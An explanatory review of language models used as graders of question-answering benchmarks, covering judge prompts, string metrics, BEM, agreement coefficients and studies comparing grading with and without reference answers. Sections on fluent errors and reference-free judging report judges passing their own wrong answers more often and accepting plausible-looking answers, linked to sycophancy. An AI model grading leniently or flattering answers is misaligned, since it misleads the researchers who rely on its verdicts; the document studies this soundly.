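# Language models as graders of question-answering correctness: how they are prompted and how far they can be trusted

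## The grading task and how agreement with people is measured

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions with recorded answers. Researchers put the questions to a computer program, usually a language model, and report the share it gets right. The program is called the system under test, its output is the candidate answer, and the recorded answer is the reference answer, or gold answer. If the system only has to pick option A, B, C or D, a few lines of code can mark its answers. If it writes in its own words, the marker has to decide whether "35" and "the answer is 35" are the same answer, and benchmarks now often leave that to a second language model, the judge. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions with official human error rates, says it is standard in recent work to give the judge the gold answer and ask only for a verdict. Marking that benchmark by hand was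 hardly practical, since 227 of its questions alone produced more than 95,000 answers.

The task has a simple form, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write as a function:

v = LLM(q, r, c)

Here q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict, Correct or Incorrect. The system's score is the share of questions with the verdict Correct. Some datasets list several reference answers for a question, and a candidate answer only has to match one of them.

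In practice the function is a short piece of text. The prompt that Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, sent to an early OpenAI model had four lines: the question (an earlier name for Beijing), the reference ("Peking"), the candidate ("Jicheng"), and "Is candidate correct?" Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tried four versions, the longest about 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and told the judge to reply with a single word. A complete prompt in the same pattern looks like this:

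```
Decide whether the candidate answer is correct.
Reply with one word: correct or incorrect.

Question: Who makes more money: NFL or Premier League?
Reference answer: National Football League
Candidate answer: the NFL
```

For a correct answer, the grader should output only the word `correct`, which a program converts to a 1 and averages with the other scores. Newer set-ups ask for a little more. The judges in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) return a true-or-false field, which a program uses to compute the score, and a written justification, which the researchers can use to investigate odd verdicts.

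Grading is less mechanical than the notation makes it look. Thakur and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to grade "Granite City" as an answer to what Aberdeen is known as. The model marked it correct with the reference answers in one order and incorrect with the same references in another.

The prompt above is zero-shot, meaning it contains only instructions and no examples of graded answers, and the judge has not been trained specifically for grading. The prompt doesn't explain that "NFL" abbreviates "National Football League", so the judge has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in the model's weights. Kamalloo and colleagues call this an "implicit memory" and give it as their reason for trying language models as graders, since nothing in the strings "Jicheng" and "Peking" shows that the two could name the same city. Even a judge that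 only compares two answers therefore uses stored knowledge, and the later disputes are about how much further it should rely on that knowledge.

"Without context" means that the judge gets only the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, with no source passage, search result or other document. In reading-comprehension datasets, by contrast, each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and a grader can look there. Judging without context is still reference-based, because the judge has the reference answer. In reference-free judging, the judge has only the question and the candidate answer.

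### Two meanings of "correct"

The model is prompted to judge whether the candidate answer is correct, which can mean either that the answer agrees with the reference or that it is true.

Suppose a dataset from 2019 includes a question about who coaches a certain town's rowing club, with "Dana Whitlock" as the reference answer. Whitlock retires in 2024 and Priya Nair takes over. In 2026, one system answers "Priya Nair", which is true but disagrees with the reference, and another answers "Dana Whitlock", which agrees with the reference but is false. A judge that compares answers with the reference will pass only the second system, while a judge that goes by the facts will pass only the first. Both follow a reasonable reading of the instruction.

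Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat these as two separate tasks. Matching takes the question, the candidate and the reference, and returns 1 if the two answers are equivalent given the question. Verification takes only the question and the candidate, and returns 1 if the candidate belongs to the set of all correct answers. The two tasks give the same verdicts when the reference is true, the question has only one right answer, and the wording makes clear how precise that answer must be. Those conditions are easy to state and surprisingly hard to meet. When Chandak and colleagues went through 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions, they kept 493 and 126 as specific enough and with a unique answer. More than a third dropped out of each. (Both sets were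 written for multiple choice, so questions meant for free answers from the start may do better.)

Lee and colleagues define a candidate as correct with respect to the reference provided. Kamalloo and colleagues instead collected human verdicts on whether an answer was true. Their annotators saw the question and answer without the reference, and could use a search engine to check the facts. Thakur and colleagues told their annotators to accept any answer semantically equivalent to one of the references. Even datasets that researchers analyse side by side can differ in this way. In *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) point out that the human labels for NQ-open, a set of real Google queries, record whether an answer is true, while those for SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia passages, record how similar two answers are. A figure for "agreement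 with people" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether those people judged answers against the facts or against a reference.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, estimated how often agreement with a reference answer differs from factual correctness. They took a sample from EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five systems whose original labels record agreement with the references. Two annotators then judged the same answers on the facts, without seeing the references. Feng et al. estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, and about 4% of those it marks correct are not. The problem is therefore mostly incomplete references, which omit some right answers or are out of date, and much less often references that are plainly wrong. The same problem arose during the development of *The Linguistic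 Knowledge Benchmark*, when many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the answer list.

### Exact match, token F1, containment and BEM

Before language models did the grading, researchers graded answers by comparing strings, and they still report the results of such comparisons. The three common measures all usually start by converting the text to lowercase, and may also remove punctuation and articles.

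Exact match gives 1 if the candidate is identical to one of the references and 0 otherwise. Substring containment gives 1 if a reference appears anywhere inside the candidate. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. With precision P, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

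and with several references the best score counts. The NFL question comes from Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, whose human graders called "the NFL" definitely correct. Here are the scores for that answer and for two longer invented ones, against the reference "National Football League":

| Candidate answer | True? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the NFL | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
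| The National Football League makes more money | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The Premier League, not the National Football League | no | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Without articles, the second and third candidates have six words each. Three of those words cover the whole reference, so P is 0.5 and R is 1 in both rows. None of the three measures distinguishes the right sentence from the wrong one. Marking the first candidate wrong is a false rejection (a correct answer graded as wrong). Marking the third one right, as containment does, is a false acceptance (a wrong answer graded as correct). With F1, the outcome also depends on the pass threshold, and Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) note in *CFMatch* that nobody agrees on what it should be.

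BEM, short for BERT matching, instead tries to learn the comparison from human verdicts. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) define a passing candidate as one that is at least as good as the reference. It may add relevant information, but it may not omit any or mislead. For example, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" passes when the reference is only "HIV/AIDS". "Rain" fails when the reference is "infrequent rain", although its F1 is 0.67.

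To create training data, the researchers split the SQuAD training questions into five parts and trained five answering models, each on four of the parts. Each model then answered the questions in the part it had not seen, and people rated the answers that did not match the reference. The researchers used the resulting 9,090 rated examples to train BERT-Base, a Google language model with 110 million parameters, for a single pass, which took less than five minutes. BEM takes the candidate, the reference and the question as input and returns a score between 0 and 1, with a score above 0.5 normally counted as equivalent. Unlike scores from the three string measures, BEM's scores can't be worked out by hand with a formula. BEM was meant to accept pairs such as "The NFL" and "National Football League". A related trained model, which takes only the two answers as input, gave that pair 0.90 in Mustafazade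 and Ebbinghaus's test.

On 5,831 test examples, BEM agreed with the human raters 89.7% of the time, against 76.0% for F1 and 54.7% for exact match. These figures somewhat overstate BEM's advantage, because the researchers had already removed every answer that matched a reference exactly. Exact match therefore marked every remaining answer wrong, and its 54.7% is roughly the share of pairs that really were different. F1 rose to 82.9% once they tuned its pass mark on the training data, which still left BEM about seven points ahead. Bulian and colleagues also tried giving the model the source passage, and on one system's answers its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.5%. Only two or three in a hundred examples needed a close look at the passage. Leaving it out therefore does little harm when comparing two short answers, at least with a model of that size, but the same can't be assumed when deciding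 whether an answer is true.

BEM transferred poorly to ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect in which many answers are a single word. When Li and colleagues ran it on 1,688 ROPES answers, it disagreed with their own marking 702 times, while F1 with a pass mark of 0.5 disagreed 51 times. BEM accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday". Opposites occur in similar sentences, so a model of this kind tends to represent them similarly, and BEM's training examples had apparently not taught it to distinguish them.

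Feng and colleagues put the old measures next to a current language-model judge in 2026, on 384 EVOUNA answers that people had checked for factual correctness. The middle column gives the average credit for wrong answers (false acceptance) and the last column the average credit withheld from right ones (false rejection):

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
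|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| Language model, correct/incorrect verdict | 0.027 | 0.198 |

BEM accepts nearly 40% of wrong answers, which makes it unsuitable for most purposes today. The judge's false rejection rate of 0.198 needs careful interpretation, because the labels record whether an answer is true, while the judge was given only the reference answers. Some of the answers it rejected were true but missing from the references, so the judge had compared them correctly.

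### Percent agreement, kappa and pi

To find out how good a judge is, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers and compare the verdicts. Every answer falls into one of four groups: both say correct (a), a false acceptance (b), a false rejection (c), or both say incorrect (d). With n answers in all, the observed agreement is

p_o = (a + d) / n

and percent agreement is that number times 100. It is easy to read and easy to inflate. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with people on 90% of the answers without having looked at any of them.

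Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce, p_e, and rescaling so that perfect agreement is 1:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

They differ in how they estimate chance. Let h be the share of answers that people mark correct and j the share that the judge marks correct. Kappa keeps the two rates apart:

p_e = h·j + (1 − h)(1 − j)

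Pi assumes that both graders share one underlying rate, the average m = (h + j)/2:

p_e = m² + (1 − m)²

If people mark 90 of 100 answers correct and a judge marks all 100 correct, percent agreement is 90. For kappa, p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0, which means agreement is at chance level. For pi, m is 0.95 and p_e = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so pi is (0.9 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05, slightly below chance.

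The small difference has a cause. Pi's chance term is always larger than kappa's by (h − j)²/2, so pi can never exceed kappa, and the two coincide only when judge and people approve the same share of answers. Kappa takes a judge's general leniency as given and builds it into the baseline. Pi counts it as disagreement. Since leniency is one of the things a test of judges ought to catch, Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi between versions of their paper, and Chandak and colleagues followed them. (Anyone copying the formula from *Judging the Judges* should take it from the appendix on kappa's theoretical problems. The appendix on metrics prints kappa's chance term under pi's name.)

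Neither coefficient says whether the benchmark score comes out right. Here are three imaginary judges, each of which disagrees with people on 10 of the same 100 answers:

| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Score it reports | Percent agreement | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Errs equally both ways | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
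| Errs only by rejecting | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The third judge has the best coefficients because it identifies all ten wrong answers, but its score is ten points too low. The second judge's score is exactly right because its mistakes cancel out. The third judge is therefore better for finding out which answers were wrong, while the second is better if only the system's accuracy matters.

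There is no agreed value above which a judge is good enough. The familiar scale on which anything over 0.8 counts as almost perfect is based on its inventors' opinion. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of these coefficients, Artstein and Poesio favour weighted versions for many labelling tasks but concede that weighting makes the values even harder to interpret. It is more useful to compare a judge's agreement with people to how well people agree with each other on the same material.

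In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, the judge and the human raters agreed that 61.2% of the answers were correct and 27.1% were incorrect. The rest were false acceptances (0.9%) and false rejections (10.8%). The paper calls the resulting 88.3% agreement high. Kappa and pi, calculated from the same figures, are both about 0.74, while the two human raters reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other. Accuracy is 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by the human raters' grades.

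Some of those false rejections were underspecified answers, which are true but less precise than the official one. The judge failed these answers, although people passed them. Thakur and colleagues instruct their annotators to fail such answers, so "December" is wrong if the reference answer is "December 20". Under that rule, the judge's verdicts on these answers would have counted as agreement.

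## The case for letting the judge use its own knowledge

Without a passage, a judge may need outside knowledge to see that two answers match, as with "Jicheng" and "Peking". Earlier researchers tried to supply this knowledge by adding alternative names from a database of facts to the list of reference answers. That helps with people and places, but such databases rarely cover numbers or everyday phrases. Kamalloo and colleagues relied instead on what a language model already knows. They gave the judge a four-line prompt ending "Is candidate correct?" and didn't tell it to go by the reference alone, or what to do if the reference looked wrong.

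Their Beijing example supports a stronger claim than it seems to. "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" are two forms of one name, and a judge that knows this is still only comparing answers. "Jicheng" isn't a form of "Peking". It is a much older name for a city on the same site, and a judge can pass it only if its weights contain the fact that Beijing once had that name. A judge with that fact could have graded the answer without any reference. The argument for using knowledge to match answers therefore slides easily into an argument for using it to verify them. (Kamalloo and colleagues report that existing automated methods missed "Jicheng", but not whether their own prompted judge did.)

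### Twelve systems on 301 questions

Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 random questions from the 3,610 in the NQ-open test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten of these search Wikipedia and return a short answer. The other two are InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, answering from memory, once with no examples in the prompt and once with 64 example questions and answers. Many answers were the same, which left 1,490 distinct ones. Two of the paper's authors marked each answer, and a third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed, mostly on questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

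The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader marked correct, for the two InstructGPT set-ups and four of the search-based systems:

| System under test | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
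| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 71.4 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT tends to answer in long sentences, which almost never equal a reference answer, so it scores far below every other system on exact match, but human graders scored it level with R2-D2. Across all 12 systems, the InstructGPT judge's scores were on average 2.9 points below the human graders' scores, and BEM's were 7.6 points below.

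The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Against the human ranking, exact match reached 0.23, token F1 0.37, BEM 0.70, the InstructGPT judge 0.75 and the GPT-4 judge 0.79. Ties aside, 0.75 means that about 88% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.23 means about 62%. The InstructGPT judge was clearly better than string matching but only slightly better than BEM, a far smaller model. It also disagreed with people about which of the 12 systems was best. People rated few-shot InstructGPT highest, 4.4 points above the zero-shot version, while the InstructGPT judge put the zero-shot version first, 9.3 points ahead of the few-shot one.

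### Which mistakes knowledge repaired

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. BEM still rejected 217 of them, the InstructGPT judge 149 and the GPT-4 judge 137. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 by cause, and this breakdown supports their argument less than the totals do. About half were different wordings of the reference, and many of those required hardly any knowledge of the world, such as matching the reference "1995" to a sentence ending in "1995", or "citizens" to "ordinary citizens". Alternative names for the same thing made up 9.3%. Another 15% differed in precision, and judging these does require factual knowledge. Someone who accepts "Orlando, Florida" where the reference for a football game's location is "Camping World Stadium" has to know where the stadium is.

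The prompted judges corrected most of these cases. They did much worse on questions with an open list of right answers, which make up about a fifth of the 493, and misjudged roughly half of them. One such question asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, where the Postal Service is correct but missing from the references. The judges did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was plainly wrong. For example, one reference gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the right answer is "Mestizos". A judge that freely used its own knowledge should have accepted many of these answers. With this prompt, the judges seem to have used their knowledge mainly to connect an answer to the reference and only occasionally to go beyond it, as when GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson" even though that name was among the references.

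A judge's own knowledge helps only if it covers the question. InstructGPT entirely made up an answer about a character called Rose in a television series, and GPT-4 declined to judge it, citing too little information about the show. GPT-4 abstained in this way twice.

### Fluent errors

The same knowledge can also lead a judge to accept a false answer. Of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers, people marked 86 as wrong. In 47 of these, the researchers found statements that no source supported, often in long answers that gave extra detail. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

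Accepting those 30 wrong answers should alone have raised the system's score by about ten points, yet the judge's score is only 5.7 points above the one from human graders. The judge must therefore have also rejected at least 13 of the system's correct answers. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the score makes the judge's grading look more accurate than it was.

One possible reason InstructGPT accepted the 30 is that it was grading its own answers. A false association in its weights that is strong enough to produce an answer can also lead it to mark that answer correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEM has almost no such associations to draw on and still accepted 18. The answers' length and confident tone probably also contributed. GPT-4's better result fits either explanation, because it had not written the answers and was also the stronger model.

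Kamalloo and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that "there appears to be no substitute for human evaluation", but in the conclusion that zero-shot prompting "can be a reasonable substitute" for it, though it cannot detect unsupported claims in long answers. The claim in the conclusion is fair for the short answers of the search-based systems, which the judge ranked much as people did, but the one in the abstract is fair for the answers of language models, the kind nearly everyone now wants to grade.

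The overrating didn't recur on the second dataset, which has 444 questions from a 2002 question-answering contest, with reference answers written as text patterns instead of fixed strings. The judge still rated zero-shot InstructGPT above the few-shot version, but it scored both too low. Only human grading placed both above the best program from 2002.

### EVOUNA: the same kind of judge on 25,000 answers

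In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built a much larger test of graders, called EVOUNA. They started with 3,610 questions from NQ-open and 2,000 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They removed questions whose answers change over time and those with broken references (one was just an opening bracket), which left 3,020 and 1,938. In spring 2023, five systems answered every question, giving 24,790 answers. The systems were the search-based DPR + FiD, three OpenAI models, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which combined a language model with web search.

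The researchers marked the answers themselves. They counted a misspelt name as wrong and, when a direct answer came with an explanation, graded only the direct answer. A second annotator marked a sample of 500 answers from each of the ten combinations of system and dataset, and agreement was high, with kappas between 0.86 and 1.00. The researchers kept references with factual errors and graded against them. One question asks whether *Star Wars* was first a book or a film, and the reference is "film", although the novel came out some months earlier. A judge that knew this and accepted "book" would have been counted as wrong. The labels therefore treat some uses of knowledge as mistakes. Feng and colleagues' later relabelling by fact addresses this problem.

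The judge was GPT-3.5, and its prompt asked for a yes or no "according to the question and golden answers". Wang and colleagues compared it with string matching (exact match for DPR + FiD, containment for the rest) and with BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in BERT's internal representation. They counted a BERTScore of 0.5 or more as correct. These are the percentages of NQ-open answers on which each grader agreed with the human label:

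| System under test | String matching | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 as judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 89.7 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

BERTScore was the worst of the three for every system. The judge beat string matching comfortably on the short answers of DPR + FiD, roughly equalled it on the three OpenAI models and lost badly on Bing Chat. Nearly all its trouble there was false rejection: it failed about 35% of the Bing Chat answers that people had passed. As a result it scored Bing Chat at 54.1%, the lowest of the five, when people's 79.9% was the highest. String matching scored every system too low, but got the human order right except for one neighbouring pair. (The paper prints two conflicting sets of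 human scores. The set used here is the one that fits its precision and recall figures.)

A lack of knowledge can't explain much of this, because agreement changed with the prompt while the model's weights, and so whatever facts they held, stayed the same. On Bing Chat's answers, which contained a lot of extra material, agreement rose from 69.5% to 80.4% when the researchers told the model to reason step by step before its verdict. It fell to 55.6% when they asked the model to give reasons for its judgment.

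The judge also passed some wrong answers. When the question was who had been the first chief minister of West Bengal, the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy, Ghosh's much better-known successor. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference, though they can't rule out other causes. Later work makes their suggestion more plausible. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, and Lee and colleagues found that judges are reliable mainly when the reference agrees with their stored knowledge.

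EVOUNA's GPT-3.5 and Kamalloo and colleagues' InstructGPT are the same OpenAI release, text-davinci-003, and in both studies it graded its own answers to questions from the same dataset. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, it marked 77.1% of its answers correct, while people marked 71.4% correct. In EVOUNA, it marked 58.8% correct, while people marked 65.5% correct. The questions and the human standard differ somewhat between the studies, but neither difference looks large enough to move the judge by 18 points. The wording of the prompt seems the most likely cause. Kamalloo and colleagues' "Is candidate correct?" lets the judge use its memory, while EVOUNA's prompt points it to the reference. Nobody has run the two prompts on the same answers, so this remains a guess.

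### Judges that can and can't answer the question

To isolate what stored knowledge contributes, later researchers have checked whether the judge could answer each question itself. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models grade answers by three weaker ones without a reference. The judge's knowledge appeared decisive. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached an F1 of 90.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 35.3 on those it had not. F1 combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that were approved.

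That gap mostly reflects how hard the questions are, rather than how well the judge grades. Questions that a strong model can answer are usually easy, so weaker models tend to get them right too. Suppose that 90% of the answers to the easy questions are correct and 20% of those to the hard ones. A judge that knows nothing and approves every answer then gets an F1 of 94.7 on the easy questions and 33.3 on the hard ones. Real judges also lean towards approval. On MMLU-Pro, all 11 approved more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the candidate answer was correct, the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

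Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, have better evidence that knowledge matters, because they graded the same answers with and without a reference. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked solutions, and added 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Experts then marked 1,200 answers by six models, three verdicts to an answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear majority. The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

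| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, judges were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer. A correct reference brought them back to a useful level, and the small Qwen model with a correct reference agreed with experts better than GPT-4o did without one. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.14 either way for GPT-4o, but the pattern holds for all five judges. On questions like these, a good reference can make up for most of the knowledge the judge lacks. The same may not be true of NQ-open, because these references contain a full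 chain of reasoning along with the final answer, while a reference like "Peking" gives only the answer and the judge has to rely on its own knowledge for the rest.

A judge can also answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro this improved grading by models that could answer more than half the questions themselves. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar split within a single judge. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.16 to 0.13 on the others. The method therefore needs a judge that usually answers correctly, and even strong models don't always do so. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid steps.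 They also found that, on average, judges passed more wrong answers when those answers were their own, especially without a human reference.

Current models could answer many more of these questions than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. This improvement helps less in grading new benchmarks, because people write them to include questions that current models miss, and a judge relying on memory is weakest on those questions.

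Small recent judges are still lenient without a reference. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested this in three languages and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) report that Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the answers that two models of similar size gave from memory, many of them wrong. Stricter judges rejected many correct answers, especially about former states. When Yue and Vance raised the pass mark of four such judges until each accepted only 35% of answers, the judges still passed 54–92% of the correct capitals of present-day countries, but only 13–45% of the correct capitals of former states. Qwen, for example, rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96 and the pass mark was 0.98.

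## The case for strict comparison with the reference answer

Chandak and colleagues distinguish matching an answer against the reference from verifying that it is true. They give the judge only the matching task, because it is usually easier and they want to avoid relying on the judge's own knowledge.

For a question with exactly one right answer, apart from differences in wording, one line captures the relation between the two tasks. Let G(q) be a perfect answerer, M(q, r, c) a perfect matcher and V(q, c) a perfect verifier, which sees no reference. Then

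V(q, c) = M(q, G(q), c)

A judge without a reference can verify a candidate answer by generating its own answer, G(q), and comparing the two. A matcher only has to compare, because the prompt provides a reference answer in place of G(q).

An MMLU-Pro question that Chandak and colleagues print shows how a reference answer makes grading easier. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0 J/K, but Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K. That is correct for the gas alone, but in a reversible process the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total is zero. Without the reference, a judge has to work out that "total" includes the surroundings, and it may well use the same formula and get the same wrong result, whereas with the reference it only has to compare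 2.89 with 0.

However, a grader can sometimes verify an answer without first answering the question. For example, someone who doesn't know how to solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. Language models may or may not benefit from such shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found them about as good at verifying answers as at producing them, with the smaller models worse at verifying. But the test was demanding, because a model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one, and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. A verifier that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of ten-option questions.

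Chandak and colleagues themselves point out that matching is harder than verification for some questions. Suppose a question asks for any graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a cycle, meaning a closed loop. The reference is a triangle with the lines A–B, B–C and C–A, and the candidate is a square with the lines P–Q, Q–R, R–S and S–P. A judge can verify the square by following its lines around, but the square doesn't match the triangle. The dataset would have to list every graph with a cycle, and there are infinitely many. Even if it listed the right graph, the points might have different names, and the judge would have to work out whether the two graphs have the same structure. (The paper calls this last problem NP-hard, a label for some of the hardest problems in computing, but nobody had proved that when the paper appeared.) Chandak and colleagues also think matching is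 unsuitable for translations, summaries, proofs and computer code, which can all be right in many different ways.

### The same answers graded with and without a reference

For their first experiment, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH. A program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions supplied the correct verdicts. The table gives each grading method's agreement with that program:

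| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with a separate verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds likeliest | 0.07 |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the small Qwen model, but without the reference it still did far worse. In the three multiple-choice rows, the disagreements arise because the system took a different test, not because a judge made a mistake. With the options in view, Qwen2.5-7B often picked the right answer to problems it couldn't solve unaided, and such cases account for 85% of the disagreements in ordinary multiple choice. When it had to give a separate verdict on each option, its accuracy was about 50%, close to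 the 52% from matching, but the low pi shows that it often got different questions right.

MATH also doesn't need a judge, since a program can grade it. Answers in ordinary language are a better test, but Chandak and colleagues had to collect human verdicts for them. They had DeepSeek V3 rate how well the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would work without answer options, kept about 5,500, and drew 800 of these from across the subjects. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) each answered 200. All four also answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, giving 792 answers. Two of the researchers graded the answers against the references, using web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question with its four answers.

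Chandak and colleagues compared judges with people on the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA questions that passed their check for specific wording and a unique answer. Judges given the reference answer agreed with people almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B came close to that level, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout were within the range of human agreement. All the judges without the reference did worse. For the two strongest of these, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, at least 80% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. Chandak and colleagues think such judges often accept an answer that looks right, and suggest a link to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever is put to them.

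Language models also became good at matching answers to a reference only fairly recently. Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, agreed with people only about as well as multiple-choice scores did. For 17 models, collecting free answers and having a judge match them generally cost no more than running the multiple-choice versions, because models write longer responses when they have options to choose from.

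Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one clearly specified answer, which removed most of the cases in which a strict comparison could give the wrong verdict. They showed that current models can compare answers well, but not how often comparison gives the right verdict on an unfiltered benchmark. Their filter also removed many of the questions in law, psychology and history, but fewer in subjects with numerical answers. They didn't test systems that try to fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

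Comparing judges with and without a reference is also difficult because the human graders relied on the reference, and they could hardly have graded GPQA questions without it. A judge that grades an answer correctly can therefore disagree with them, as with EVOUNA's *Star Wars* question.

Krumdick and colleagues, in the finance study discussed in the previous section, explicitly required their experts to grade as if the reference were correct, even when they noticed an error in it. This rule accounts for some of the measured benefit of a reference, though probably not most of it, because other tests in the study also found a benefit. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa with the experts was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, so an unrelated reference made little difference. Human-written references raised it to 0.69. GPT-4o's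 own answers, once people had checked that they were correct, raised it to 0.61, which was not significantly different from the result with human references. The benefit seems to come from having a correct answer in the prompt, whether a person or a model wrote it.

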